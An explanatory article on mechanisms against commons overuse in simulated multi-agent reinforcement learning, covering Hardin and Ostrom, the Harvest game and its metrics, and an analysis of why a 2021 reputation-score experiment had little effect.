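# Mechanisms against overuse of a commons in simulated multi-agent systems, and why learning agents often ignore them

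## What is overuse of a commons, and what can a mechanism change?

A common-pool resource, or commons, is a resource that many can use, where excluding anyone is hard and each unit taken leaves less for others. Fisheries, groundwater basins and grazing land are standard examples. Overuse means taking units faster than the resource can replace them. Computer scientists have built simulated commons in which groups of software agents learn by trial and error how to harvest a shared supply of fish or apples. The agents often exhaust the supply. Researchers then add a mechanism, which is a rule that changes the agents' rewards, options or information, or the consequences of their actions, in order to change the group outcome. Examples include a tax on large harvests and a public score of each agent's past conduct. Many of these mechanisms leave the agents' behaviour almost unchanged.

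### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's fisheries

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), separates a commons into a stock and a flow. The stock is the resource system, such as a fishing ground and its fish. The flow is the units it yields for people to take, such as tons of fish. A renewable resource lasts as long as people on average take no more than the stock replaces. A commons differs from a public good, such as a weather forecast, because the units one person takes are no longer available to others. Too many boats can get in each other's way within a single season. They can also destroy the stock that produces the fish, as Ostrom writes in *Reformulating the Commons*.

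*The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), is the best-known account of how this happens. It describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. The extra animal also damages the grass, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman reasons the same way and keeps adding animals. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. He proposed private property or something like it for land, and coercive laws or taxes for air and water, which nobody can fence. His most everyday example is the parking meter, which lets a city discourage all-day parking without forbidding it, by making each further hour cost more.

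Ostrom replied with field evidence. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and compared 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems in detail. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had informal rules about who could fish in a given place and how. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems themselves, and 18 of those performed well. Users who had organised themselves always had rules about who could use the resource and how to divide the yield, along with some form of monitoring and local punishment. Depletion is therefore not inevitable, even without an outside authority.

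Users do not always avoid overuse, however. With Roy Gardner and James Walker, Ostrom also ran laboratory experiments in which eight people each decided how many tokens to put into a shared resource. Selfish play should have led to a total of 64 tokens, but 36 would have earned the group considerably more. Subjects who could not communicate put in even more than 64. Letting subjects talk reduced overuse and raised joint earnings, even though they had no way to enforce promises. A simulated learner usually starts like the subjects who could not communicate, with no history and no means of making an agreement.

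In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), Hardin wrote that, judging by his critics, the most serious mistake in his original essay was leaving out the word "unmanaged". A managed commons may work or fail, depending on the details of its management. Simulations let researchers study those details while completely controlling the agents' rewards and information.

### Five agents and a hundred fish

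Suppose five agents share a lake that holds 100 fish. In each round, every agent takes some, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100. If each agent takes ten, the 50 fish left double back to 100, and the harvest can go on indefinitely. GovSim, a test for agents built from language models, has similar fishery rules.

If one agent takes eleven fish, only 49 remain, and they become 98, two fewer than if it had taken ten. If the five then make up the loss by taking 48 in total and share the reduction equally, each gives up 0.4 of a fish. The agent that took the extra fish is still 0.6 ahead, but the other four lose 1.6 between them, so the group loses one fish overall. If all five take eleven, 45 fish remain and become 90, so each agent has one more fish now and two fewer next round.

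The gain depends on how many agents share the lake. A single owner would bear the full loss of two fish and end up one fish behind, so it has no reason to overfish. With two agents, the taker would break even, and with a hundred, it would keep 0.98 of its extra fish. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) gives the general condition from economic theory: agents keep taking as long as their share of the added cost is smaller than their gain from one more unit.

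The sum also assumes that the group repairs the damage. If the agents take one surplus fish and then go back to taking 50 a round, the shortfall doubles every round. The lake holds 98 fish, then 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36, which is too few for another catch of 50.

A charge of more than 0.6 on each fish over ten would make taking the eleventh fish unprofitable. A charge of 1.6 would make the taker bear the whole cost of 2, its own 0.4 plus the 1.6 that would otherwise fall on the others. The difference matters when agents value fish differently. Suppose one agent values an extra fish today at 1.5. The group loses if the agent takes it, because the total cost is 2. Under a charge of 0.7, the agent would still gain 0.4 by taking the fish, but under a charge of 1.6 it would lose 0.5, so it would leave the fish alone. An agent that valued the fish at 3 would pay the 1.6 and take it, and the group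 as a whole would be better off.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

In most simulations, the agents don't have access to any of this arithmetic. They use reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step, an agent receives part of the simulation's state as input, called its observation. It acts according to its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions based on observations, and then receives a reward.

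In the version that Perolat and colleagues used, each agent estimates how much reward will follow from each action, given what it currently observes. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes one at random. After every step, it moves its estimate towards the sum of the reward it just received and the most it expects from the next situation. An agent in the lake would therefore learn the effects of restraint only by sometimes holding back, and the benefit would arrive a round late, mixed with the effects of what four others did.

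Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The designer sets a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces each reward more the later it arrives. With a factor of 0.9 per round, the taker's future loss of 0.4 counts as only 0.36, so its net gain rises to 0.64 and a larger charge is needed to deter it. People also discount the future to different degrees. Ostrom observes that local fishers who hope their grandchildren will fish the same waters value the future yield more than trawler crews who can move elsewhere.

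Most of the early experiments use independent learners, which learn only from their own observations and rewards and treat the other agents as part of the environment. When the other agents change their behaviour, the environment appears to the learner to have changed. In the usual result, described in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), each agent improves its own return, which is not aligned with the group's welfare, and the agents often come to act greedily unless someone modifies the rewards or incentives.

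In game theory, an agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. If the other four agents are going to empty the lake this round, a fish left in the water will never breed, so the best response is to catch as many as possible. When all five follow that policy, they are in equilibrium, because none gains by stopping alone.

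This also affects how large the charge must be. A charge of 0.6 was right for a healthy lake. In a lake that the others are about to empty, taking an extra fish does not reduce the taker's future catch, so the fish is worth a full 1 and a charge of 0.7 no longer deters anyone. For agents that give the future full weight, a charge of 0.7 leaves two equilibria, one in which everyone takes ten and one in which everyone grabs and pays. A charge of 1.6 removes the second. A designer who calculates a tax for a healthy lake and then tests it on agents that have already learned to strip the lake may conclude that taxes do not work, when this tax was just too small to deter those agents.

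### The game written out

Researchers write situations like this down as a partially observed Markov game. (The name "partially observable stochastic game", as *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) mentions, refers to the same thing.) Perolat and colleagues defined one for Harvest, a grid-world game in which apples regrow faster when more apples are left nearby. For $N$ agents, the game has these parts:

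- A set of states $S$. In the lake, a state is the number of fish, together with anything else the simulation keeps track of, such as who took how many last round.
- A set of actions $A^i$ for each agent $i$. Here these are the numbers of fish the agent may try to take.
- A transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and everybody's actions. The lake has no chance in it, and the next stock is simply $\min(100,\ 2(s - c))$, where $s$ is the present stock and $c$ the total catch.
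- An observation function $O(s, i)$, which determines what agent $i$ sees when the state is $s$.
- A reward function $r^i$ for each agent, which depends on the state and on all the actions. In the lake, it is the number of fish the agent catches.

Agent $i$'s policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$ gives the probability of each action for each observation. The agent's aim is to make its expected discounted reward as large as possible:

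$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r^i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $a_t$ is the actions of all the agents at time $t$. A best response to $\pi^{-i}$, the policies of every agent except $i$, is any policy $\pi^i$ that maximizes $V^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i})$. The policies form an equilibrium when each agent's policy is a best response to the others.

The observation function determines what each agent sees. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this may or may not include what the other agents did. In the lake, an agent might see the whole stock, or only its own catch. Murphy's general definition lets a policy depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far, while Perolat and colleagues define policies that depend only on the current observation. An agent with such a policy cannot retaliate for last round's overfishing unless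 its current observation contains some trace of it.

### Four places where a mechanism can enter

A mechanism has to change at least one part of this game, and four parts are open to it.

| Part of the game | In the lake without a mechanism | A mechanism that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Each fish is worth 1 to the agent that catches it | A tax or fine: 1.6 for every fish over ten |
| Available actions | An agent may try to take any number | A quota: no agent can take more than ten |
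| Transitions | Every agent fishes again next round, whatever it did | Exclusion: an agent that takes eleven sits out the next round |
| Observations | Agents see the number of fish | A public record of catches, or a reputation score for each agent |

A reputation score is a number or label that summarises an agent's past conduct and that others may be able to see. A quota is the most direct of these mechanisms in a simulation. If the limit is ten fish, the simulation can remove the option of taking an eleventh, so even an agent that has learned nothing will comply. A quota also assumes the most, because outside a simulation somebody has to enforce the limit. Ostrom mentions rules that fail because nobody can check whether people keep them.

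Real mechanisms often change more than one part of the game. Agents in Harvest can fire a "time-out beam" that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Neither firing the beam nor being hit by it directly changes an agent's reward, but the agent that is hit loses the apples it could have collected during that time, and the agent that fires loses a little time chasing and aiming. The beam therefore gives each agent an extra action and changes the game's transitions. In the experiments with people on which Perolat and colleagues modelled the game, participants could instead pay a fee to reduce somebody else's score, which changes the rewards. Perolat and colleagues considered the beam more realistic because it has an effect within the game, not just on the scores.

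*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents built from language models, compares four families of mechanism: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. A mediator lets agents delegate their choice of action to it, and it chooses for them after seeing who has delegated. A contract is a binding agreement, made before play, to transfer reward between agents under stated conditions, for instance to share the benefit with whoever gave up reward to cooperate. It changes rewards only after agents sign it, and signing is a new action for them. Repetition means that players can lose future rewards because of how they act now, but for rational players it supports cooperation only if they do not know when the game will end.

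### Acting on rewards, or only supplying information

Economists distinguish mechanism design from information design. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Static Information Design*, describe mechanism design as taking the players' information as given and designing the rules of the game, while information design takes the rules as given and designs the information. Someone who designs only the information cannot change outcomes or force the players to do anything (Bergemann and Morris, *Information Design*, 2019). Builders of simulated commons tend to call both "mechanisms", which obscures this large practical difference. *CoopEval*, for example, groups reputation (information) with contracts (rules).

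*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction to learning agents. A reward enters directly into the quantity an agent is learning to increase, but information does not, so the agent can ignore it. A self-interested agent has reason to act on a message only when doing so raises its own reward, so a message that benefits only the sender can be expected to have no effect.

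In the lake example, a mechanism could impose a charge of 1.6 or publicly label every agent that took more than ten fish last round. The charge turns the eleventh fish from a gain of 0.6 into a loss of 1. An agent can learn this from its own rewards without knowing that the charge exists. However, it must try both ten and eleven fish often enough to notice which gives the higher reward, and learning can fail at that step.

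With the label alone, the eleventh fish is still worth 0.6. That changes only if the other agents treat a labelled agent worse. If they can shut it out of the next round, when it would otherwise have caught 9.6 fish, a one-in-sixteen chance of exclusion cancels the gain, and any higher chance makes overfishing a losing choice. So the label could in principle deter overfishing even if exclusion is unlikely. But the other agents must see the label, have some action that hurts the labelled agent, and gain by using it. That gain is doubtful if shutting someone out takes effort and all the others enjoy the benefit. The other agents must then learn to use the action, and the overfisher must learn that its label leads to exclusion.

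Fines that agents impose on one another fall between the two cases. A fine lowers the offender's reward just as a tax does, but it is imposed only if other agents choose to do so, and those agents are pursuing their own rewards.

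## What do learning agents do in a simulated commons without a mechanism?

Researchers have tested many mechanisms, including reputation scores and binding contracts, in Harvest, also known as the commons game. Perolat and colleagues introduced the game in 2017 and studied how selfish agents learn to play it without any added mechanism. The agents stripped the map of apples, as Hardin would have predicted, but later in training they recovered by knocking one another out of the game. Anyone who adds a mechanism to Harvest has to separate its effect from that recovery.

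### How Harvest works

Harvest takes place on a grid of squares, some of which can grow apples. An agent that steps onto an apple collects it and earns a reward of 1. Nothing else directly changes an agent's reward. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire the time-out beam. It sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. An agent appears blue in its own view and every other agent appears red, so it can see that another agent is stripping a patch of apples but cannot recognise that agent later.

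At each step, an empty apple square may grow a new apple. The chance depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No regrowth |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

If agents eat every apple in an area, nothing grows there until the episode ends, after about 1,000 steps, and the map resets.

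For example, in a plus-shaped patch of five apple squares, far from any other apples, each square is within two squares of all the others. An agent that eats all five apples gets only those five, because none grow back. If it always leaves three, the two empty squares each have a 0.05 chance of regrowth per step, which comes to 0.1 apples per step, or about 100 over an episode. If it leaves only two, growth falls to 0.03 apples per step.

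The last apple matters most. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for learning agents, points out that a lone agent has no reason to eat it, except near the end of an episode, whereas an agent in a group has reason to eat it before somebody else does. It doesn't take much competition. With one apple left in the plus-shaped patch, waiting a step brings 0.04 new apples on average. The agents of Perolat and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. If $p$ is the chance that a rival takes the last apple during that step, waiting pays only when

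$$0.99\,(1-p)\,(1 + 0.04) > 1,$$

which means that $p$ must be below about 0.03. An agent that expects a rival to turn up within 30 steps or so should eat the apple.

Agents also choose whether to fire the beam. In the main experiment it was ten squares long and five wide, and any agent it hit disappeared from the game for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues call this tagging.

### Four measures of how a group is doing

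One agent's reward is a poor measure of the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues track four numbers. In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of agents, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, $R^i$ is the total reward of agent $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average.

Efficiency is the group's harvest per step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

If twelve agents collect 50 apples each in 1,000 steps, efficiency is 0.6.

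Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that adds up the differences between every pair of agents:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lvert R^i - R^j \rvert}{2N \sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}$$

It equals 1 when all agents collect the same amount. When one agent out of twelve collects everything, it falls to one twelfth.

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

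$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right]$$

Here $r^i_t$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500. If the agents take the same number of apples at a steady rate in the first 200 steps and get none afterward, the score is about 100, while efficiency and equality don't change. The measure captures only timing, so a group that collected one apple each at step 900 would score 900.

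Peace is the average number of agents in play. If $d^i$ is the number of steps that agent $i$ spends in time-out during an episode, then:

$$P = N - \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[d^1 + d^2 + \dots + d^N\right]$$

With twelve agents and no tagging, peace is 12. Each hit makes one agent lose 25 steps, so 40 hits in a 1,000-step episode lower peace by one.

Researchers still use these measures but scale them differently, so raw scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) also divides peace by the number of agents, which turns it into a proportion. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) reports efficiency as apples per agent per episode.

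### From plenty to collapse and back

Perolat and colleagues first put a single agent on a small map, where an agent moving at random would sometimes eat every apple. The agent's returns rose steadily during training, and it learned a route close to the best possible one. This shows that an agent trained this way can learn the benefits of leaving apples to regrow, at least when no other agent is there to take them.

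They then trained twelve agents together on a larger open map, designed so that several agents could easily strip it but one could not. Each agent learned independently using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the rewards. The agents acted entirely at random at first, and the share of random actions gradually fell to one in ten.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, a phase that Perolat and colleagues call naivety, the agents wandered and ate whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group's harvest was close to the highest it would ever reach. The agents learned to head for dense clusters of apples and not to fire the beam, since firing it gained them nothing while there was enough for everyone.

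The agents then became so good at finding apples that the patches had no time to regrow, and the map was bare about 500 steps into an episode. At the low point of training, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had when its members moved at random.

From about episode 1,500, in the phase called maturity, the harvest and its sustainability started to climb again. The agents had learned that when apples are scarce, tagging a rival removes it and leaves more for the agent that fired. At first they tagged each other only when few apples were left, but later they also did so when apples were increasingly plentiful. Random actions may have helped them discover the benefit of tagging. An agent that chooses at random among eight actions on one step in ten still fires on just over 1% of its steps, even after learning that firing is useless.

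Peace fell steadily during this phase, while efficiency and sustainability ended slightly above their starting levels. Some agents were always in time-out, so fewer were harvesting at once, which gave the apples time to regrow.

### How dependable is the recovery?

Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tagging beam switched off. The agents often emptied the map before the end of the episode, and sustainability ended considerably lower than with the beam on. This is fairly good evidence that the twelve agents had not learned restraint in the first experiment. If they had, they should have been able to learn it without the beam too.

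A time-out beam doesn't guarantee a recovery, though. Wu and Silva trained ten deep Q-learners in Harvest with a beam, as the baseline for a test of reputation scores. The agents' harvest peaked early at about 67 apples each, then fell to roughly 50. Sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260. Wu and Silva report no recovery, although training continued for more than 5,000 episodes, far beyond the point at which the 2017 group began to recover.

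Caftory and colleagues did reproduce the 2017 pattern with deep Q-learning, but they show only one run. When they switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a newer and now more common algorithm, the agents fell into the tragedy and stayed there, however long they trained. Caftory and colleagues suggest this may be because PPO learns from recent play. Once every agent is greedy, PPO has only greedy play to learn from, whereas a deep Q-learner can reuse older experience. That can't be the whole explanation, since Wu and Silva's agents were deep Q-learners too. The experiments also differ in the number of agents and how far each agent can see, and nobody seems to have tested which of these differences matters.

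*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster set of versions of Harvest and similar games, shows roughly how much selfish learners lose. PPO agents trained on their own individual rewards had a return of 67 on an open map, while PPO agents trained on a shared reward reached 420. When Guo and colleagues mixed the two kinds of agent on the open map, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns, because it typically ate the last apple in a patch.

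### Territory as an unplanned solution

A sole owner has no reason to overfish a lake or strip an orchard. Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent could make itself an owner by force. They again trained twelve agents, but let only one use the beam. That agent learned to drive the others out of part of the map and harvest sustainably there. It moved over a smaller area than the others and collected more apples. The other eleven shared most of the map and generally stripped it.

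This looks a lot like Hardin's proposal of private property, except that no law created it and the owner had to defend it constantly. People do something similar. Perolat and colleagues cite territories in lobster fisheries and a laboratory game in which participants divided a shared resource among themselves.

In a further experiment, all twelve agents could fire, and walls divided the map into regions. The easier it was to keep others out of a region, the more unequal the harvest became. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but on a map where one region had denser apples, the other agents never caught up. With extra entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no such advantage.

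Walls can also limit the damage from selfish agents. In Guo and colleagues' version with two separate rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to hurt the others badly, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

The tagging beam eased one conflict between individual and group interests but created another, because agents had an incentive to tag more than was best for the group. Perolat and colleagues showed this with a Schelling diagram, a graph that compares the payoffs of two choices as the number of other players making each choice varies. After 3,000 episodes, agents that tagged earned more than agents that didn't, whatever the rest of the group did, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to tag. But the average return was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers.

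Fairer solutions, such as taking turns, are possible in principle. *Melting Pot 2.0* mentions this possibility but adds that its developers had never seen agents spontaneously learn to take turns.

### What to compare a mechanism with

Suppose that in an ordinary run, an average of four out of twelve agents are in time-out, which takes 160 hits per 1,000 steps. A designer then introduces a fine for tagging, and the agents stop tagging. All twelve are now on the map, 50% more harvesters than before, and they may well strip it of apples. If they do, sustainability will fall even though peace has risen. Someone who looked only at the harvest would conclude that the fine had failed, when it had stopped the tagging as intended and so ended the time-outs that were protecting the apples.

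A designer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit a mechanism with a recovery that would have happened without it. This can happen if the designer trains agents with the mechanism for 4,000 episodes but compares them with untreated agents at episode 1,200. The untreated agents need to train for just as long.

A sound test therefore needs at least four sets of runs, with and without the mechanism, each with and without the beam. An improvement in the runs without the beam cannot come from agents knocking each other out, while comparing the runs with the beam shows whether the mechanism adds to the effect of that conflict or interferes with it. Some mechanisms, such as a reputation score that helps agents decide whom to tag, need the beam to work, and the runs without it would show how much of their effect depends on tagging.

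The designer also has to look at all four measures. Territory can produce a good harvest that is shared very unequally, and the main score in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the average return per agent, doesn't measure this inequality. Plentiful apples don't prove success either, because agents may be harvesting too few. Guo and colleagues rewarded some agents for being altruistic and found that they sometimes left so many apples for others that the total harvest fell. In extreme cases, agents might collect no apples at all.

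### Later versions of the game

The 2017 result is now mainly of historical interest. It came from small neural networks and a learning algorithm that most researchers in the field no longer use for this kind of work. Researchers still use the game, but in so many versions that a reader can't tell from the name "Harvest" alone what conditions the agents faced.

The first Melting Pot collection, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), made regrowth much slower. The chance that an apple regrows on an empty square is 0.025 per step with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, and 0.001 with one. The last apple in the plus-shaped patch would bring only a tenth as much new growth as under the 2017 rules. *Melting Pot 2.0* has three maps, and agents see an area of 11 by 11 squares. One map is open, one has rooms that a single agent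 can defend, and one has rooms with two entrances, so two agents must trust each other to guard them and not overharvest.

Other researchers have changed the beam. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), the beam moves a tagged agent to a random starting point instead of removing it. Tagging can still drive a rival away from a patch, but it no longer reduces the number of harvesters, which had brought about the recovery in 2017. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, agents see only a 7-by-7 area and can tag only their immediate neighbours. In a test with two agents, each earned about 0.3 per step when both held back and left each other alone, and about 0.06 when both grabbed and tagged.

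In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026), agents can see the whole map. The basic version has two agents and one tree with 16 apples on an 8-by-8 grid, and a larger one has four agents and three trees. In the larger version, which included a sudden loss of apples partway through, PPO agents still ate the last apple in 25 of 50 test episodes. Agents moving at random ate it in all 50, so learning helped here, whereas in 2017 random play had kept the apples plentiful. The health of the commons therefore depends on the map and the number of agents as well as on what the agents learn.

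Researchers have also used the game outside reinforcement learning. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of five language-model agents a version in which the agents had to work out the reward and regrowth rules themselves. Every team exhausted the orchard.

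## What happened when a reputation score was added to the Harvest game?

To protect the apples in Harvest, Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski (2021, *AISC5 Retrospective*) gave each agent a public reputation score that fell when the agent ate apples the group could not spare or tagged another agent. The agents then tagged each other slightly less, but the size, timing and equality of the harvest hardly changed. The researchers did this work at AI Safety Camp, a four-month online programme in which new collaborators try out AI safety research, and they explained why they thought it had failed.

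### Why the team left rewards alone

In 2017, Perolat and colleagues found a recovery in which agents saved the apples by knocking one another out of the game. Dougherty and colleagues started from this result, which they thought had alarming implications for real shared resources, though they acknowledged that the 2017 paper only aimed to describe what agents do. They wanted a group that harvested peacefully and used force only against agents likely to exploit the others.

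Dougherty and colleagues initially considered rewarding agents for having a good reputation. This had a precedent in a model by Zhu and Kirley, whose agents maximised a weighted mix of their own wealth and a measure of the resource's condition. The team rejected the idea as unrealistic because they did not expect that persuading people to harvest more sustainably would solve most real commons problems.

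That is a good argument against giving agents a preference for sustainability, but a weaker one against fines. A fine, like a parking meter, changes what people pay without changing what they want. In a simulation, both changes are made through the agent's reward, so the team ruled out both by leaving rewards unchanged.

The score therefore only gave the agents information, and the plan depended on how they used it. They had to notice that low scorers tended to strip the map, and then discover that tagging them left more apples for everyone else, including the tagger. Once agents regularly tagged low scorers, a greedy agent would lose more from time-outs than it gained from extra apples, and it could learn to hold back.

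### How the score worked

The team built its own copy of Harvest, including the time-out beam, and ended an episode early if the agents ate every apple. Ten agents played at once, each trained separately to maximise only its own reward.

An agent received its view of the map as a stack of grids. One grid had a 1 wherever there was an apple and a 0 everywhere else, and two others marked walls and agents in the same way. The team added a grid showing each visible agent's reputation score. With this grid, agents could tell a greedy rival from a restrained one on sight, which they could not do in the 2017 game.

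A central program updated the scores at every step, using rules that the team had written in advance:

| What the agent does | Effect on its score |
|---|---|
| Harvests an apple | Falls, and falls further if the apple is isolated |
| Passes near an apple without harvesting it | Rises, and rises further if the apple is isolated |
| Tags another agent | Falls |

Isolated apples affect the score more because regrowth depends on them most. Dougherty and colleagues do not give the weights, but suppose that eating the last apple in a patch subtracts 5 points, passing it by adds 5, and tagging subtracts 2. Starting from zero, an agent that eats the apple drops to −5. An agent that passes it by rises to 5, then falls to 3 if it tags a rival heading for the apple. Agents that meet these two later can tell from their scores which is more likely to strip the next patch.

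### Three trials and a negligible effect

The team ran one trial without the beam or the scores, one with the beam alone, and one with both. Agents with both tagged each other slightly less often than agents with the beam alone. The scores had a negligible effect on rewards, sustainability and equality, especially compared with removing the beam. It was also unclear whether agents aimed at the right targets, because the team could not tell whether agents that readily ate isolated apples spent more time in time-out than careful ones.

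Dougherty and colleagues had expected violence to go with lower rewards, but they found that tagging agents with the beam raised total reward and lowered sustainability. In 2017, by contrast, agents with a beam had harvested more sustainably than agents without one. If tagging raises total reward, a reputation score that falls with tagging gives low scores to agents who helped the harvest. The team thought that agents might then learn to cooperate with low scorers instead of shunning them.

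These results are weak evidence. Dougherty and colleagues present them as graphs, with no effect sizes in the text, and do not state how many times they repeated each trial, how long they trained the agents or which learning algorithm they used. Training time and algorithm could matter because the 2017 agents needed about 1,500 episodes to begin recovering, while the PPO agents of Caftory and colleagues never recovered. The number of repeats could matter too. When Wu and Silva trained agents ten times with reputations based only on what each agent had seen for itself, sustainability varied considerably from run to run. If Dougherty and colleagues ran each trial only once, the small drop in tagging could be due to chance, and they could have missed an effect on the harvest.

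The team also didn't run a trial with the scores but without the beam. It would have shown whether agents used the scores in any other way, such as racing a greedy rival to a patch. Dougherty and colleagues discuss harvesting and tagging as separate parts of the score and call both ineffective, but they describe only one trial with scores, so a reader can't tell what either part did by itself.

### What the team thought went wrong

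Dougherty and colleagues judged that leaving the rewards unchanged had made the problem much harder than they expected. They wrote that the agents did not learn that they could earn more by defecting against defectors or cooperating with cooperators. In Harvest, defecting against an agent could mean tagging it or eating the apples it had spared.

This explanation assumes that defecting against defectors would have increased an agent's reward, and that the agents failed to discover this. The trials do not show that it would have. If there was no such benefit to discover, longer training or a better algorithm would not have helped.

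The team also suspected that the ten agents' policies were too similar for agents to learn anything from the differences. Suppose that during a 25-step time-out, a greedy neighbour would have taken two apples that the tagger can now eat, and a restrained neighbour would have taken one. If the tagger loses half an apple in the time it takes to fire, it gains by tagging either neighbour, whatever their scores. If it loses three apples, it gains by tagging neither. Unless the tagger has to choose between the two, the scores affect its decision only when firing would lose it between one and two apples. If the neighbours would have taken 1.6 and 1.4 apples, that range narrows to between 1.4 and 1.6.

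In the 2017 game, tagging seems to have had little downside for the agent doing it, since Perolat and colleagues found that by late in training it benefited an agent regardless of what the others did. Such agents do well by tagging whoever is nearby. If the 2021 copy worked the same way, its agents had little use for a reputation score.

The team had no time to investigate. They had spent several months, most of the camp, building their own version of Harvest, and first tested the scores shortly before the final presentations. They later thought they could have adapted the version made by DeepMind, whose researchers created the game. They also wrote that they could have changed their approach after the first failure if they had recognised earlier that similar policies might be a problem.

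### Explanations the trials did not test

Several features of the design might also explain the failure. The suggestions below are hypotheses that none of the three trials tested.

The grid of scores may have been hard to learn from, although Dougherty and colleagues do not give this as an explanation. The other grids contained only zeros and ones. A running score can drift far outside that range, and neural networks often learn poorly when one input is on a very different scale from the rest. The scores may also have measured greed poorly. An agent eating through a dense patch passes several apples for each one it takes. If the program credited it for every apple it passed, its score could have risen while it stripped the patch.

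Dougherty and colleagues also do not state whether an agent could see its own score. If it could not, it had no way to connect a fall in its score with the time-outs that followed. It could still have learned that time-outs tend to follow eating isolated apples, but only if other agents retaliated quickly and reliably. Some later designs do give agents this information. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that choose actions using an estimate of their own reputation as well as their opinions of others.

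A more serious problem may be that tagging was the only way to penalise a greedy agent, and it lowered the tagger's own score. With the numbers used earlier, an agent that spares the last apple in a patch and then tags five greedy agents ends up with a score of −5, the same as an agent that ate the apple, so other agents can't tell the two apart by score. If they did learn to tag low scorers, they would also tag the agents that protect the apples.

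The team's original idea of reputation would have avoided this. They described an agent with a bad reputation as one that defects against trustworthy agents, but the score they used did not depend on whom an agent had tagged. Reputation researchers make the same distinction between image scoring, an early rule that bases an agent's reputation only on what it did, and later rules, such as standing, that also take into account the reputation of the agent it acted toward. According to Song and colleagues, the later rules lead to more robust and widespread cooperation.

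Agents can also tag for reasons other than enforcement. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) describes games in which agents can zap one another, much as agents in Harvest tag, and notes that they may do so just to compete for food. Groups in these games improved their returns even though total zapping did not change noticeably in one game and rose in another, so the improvement must have come from how agents used zapping. The slight drop in tagging in the 2021 reputation project therefore reveals little about whether agents were using the scores. To find out, the team would have needed to measure whom the agents tagged.

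Finally, an agent that tagged an offender did the work alone, while every agent nearby could benefit from the apples this saved. Each agent would therefore rather leave the tagging to others, which is called second-order free-riding. Free-riding can't be the whole explanation if tagging helped the tagger as much as it did in 2017, but the 2017 agents could fire at whoever was closest. Chasing a low scorer across the map takes more time than tagging a nearby rival, and most of the extra benefit goes to others.

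In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), agents did learn to punish offenders, which were visibly marked. Punishment increased first, as the agents got better at it, and they learned to avoid breaking the rule only afterward. However, those agents had a direct incentive to punish marked players, while the agents in the 2021 project had no comparable reason to tag low scorers. If agents have to learn enforcement before restraint, the 2021 project may have stalled at enforcement.

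### Two later designs that worked

Wu and Silva's 2026 experiment also tested reputation on ten agents in Harvest, but it differed from the 2021 project in several of these respects:

| | Dougherty and colleagues | Wu and Silva |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's reward | Apples only | Apples plus its own reputation |
| How it sees the reputation of others | Scores in an extra grid | Yellow for good or neutral standing, red for bad |
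| Effect of tagging an agent in bad standing | Lowers the tagger's score | None on the tagger's reputation |
| Effect on the harvest | Negligible | More than doubled |

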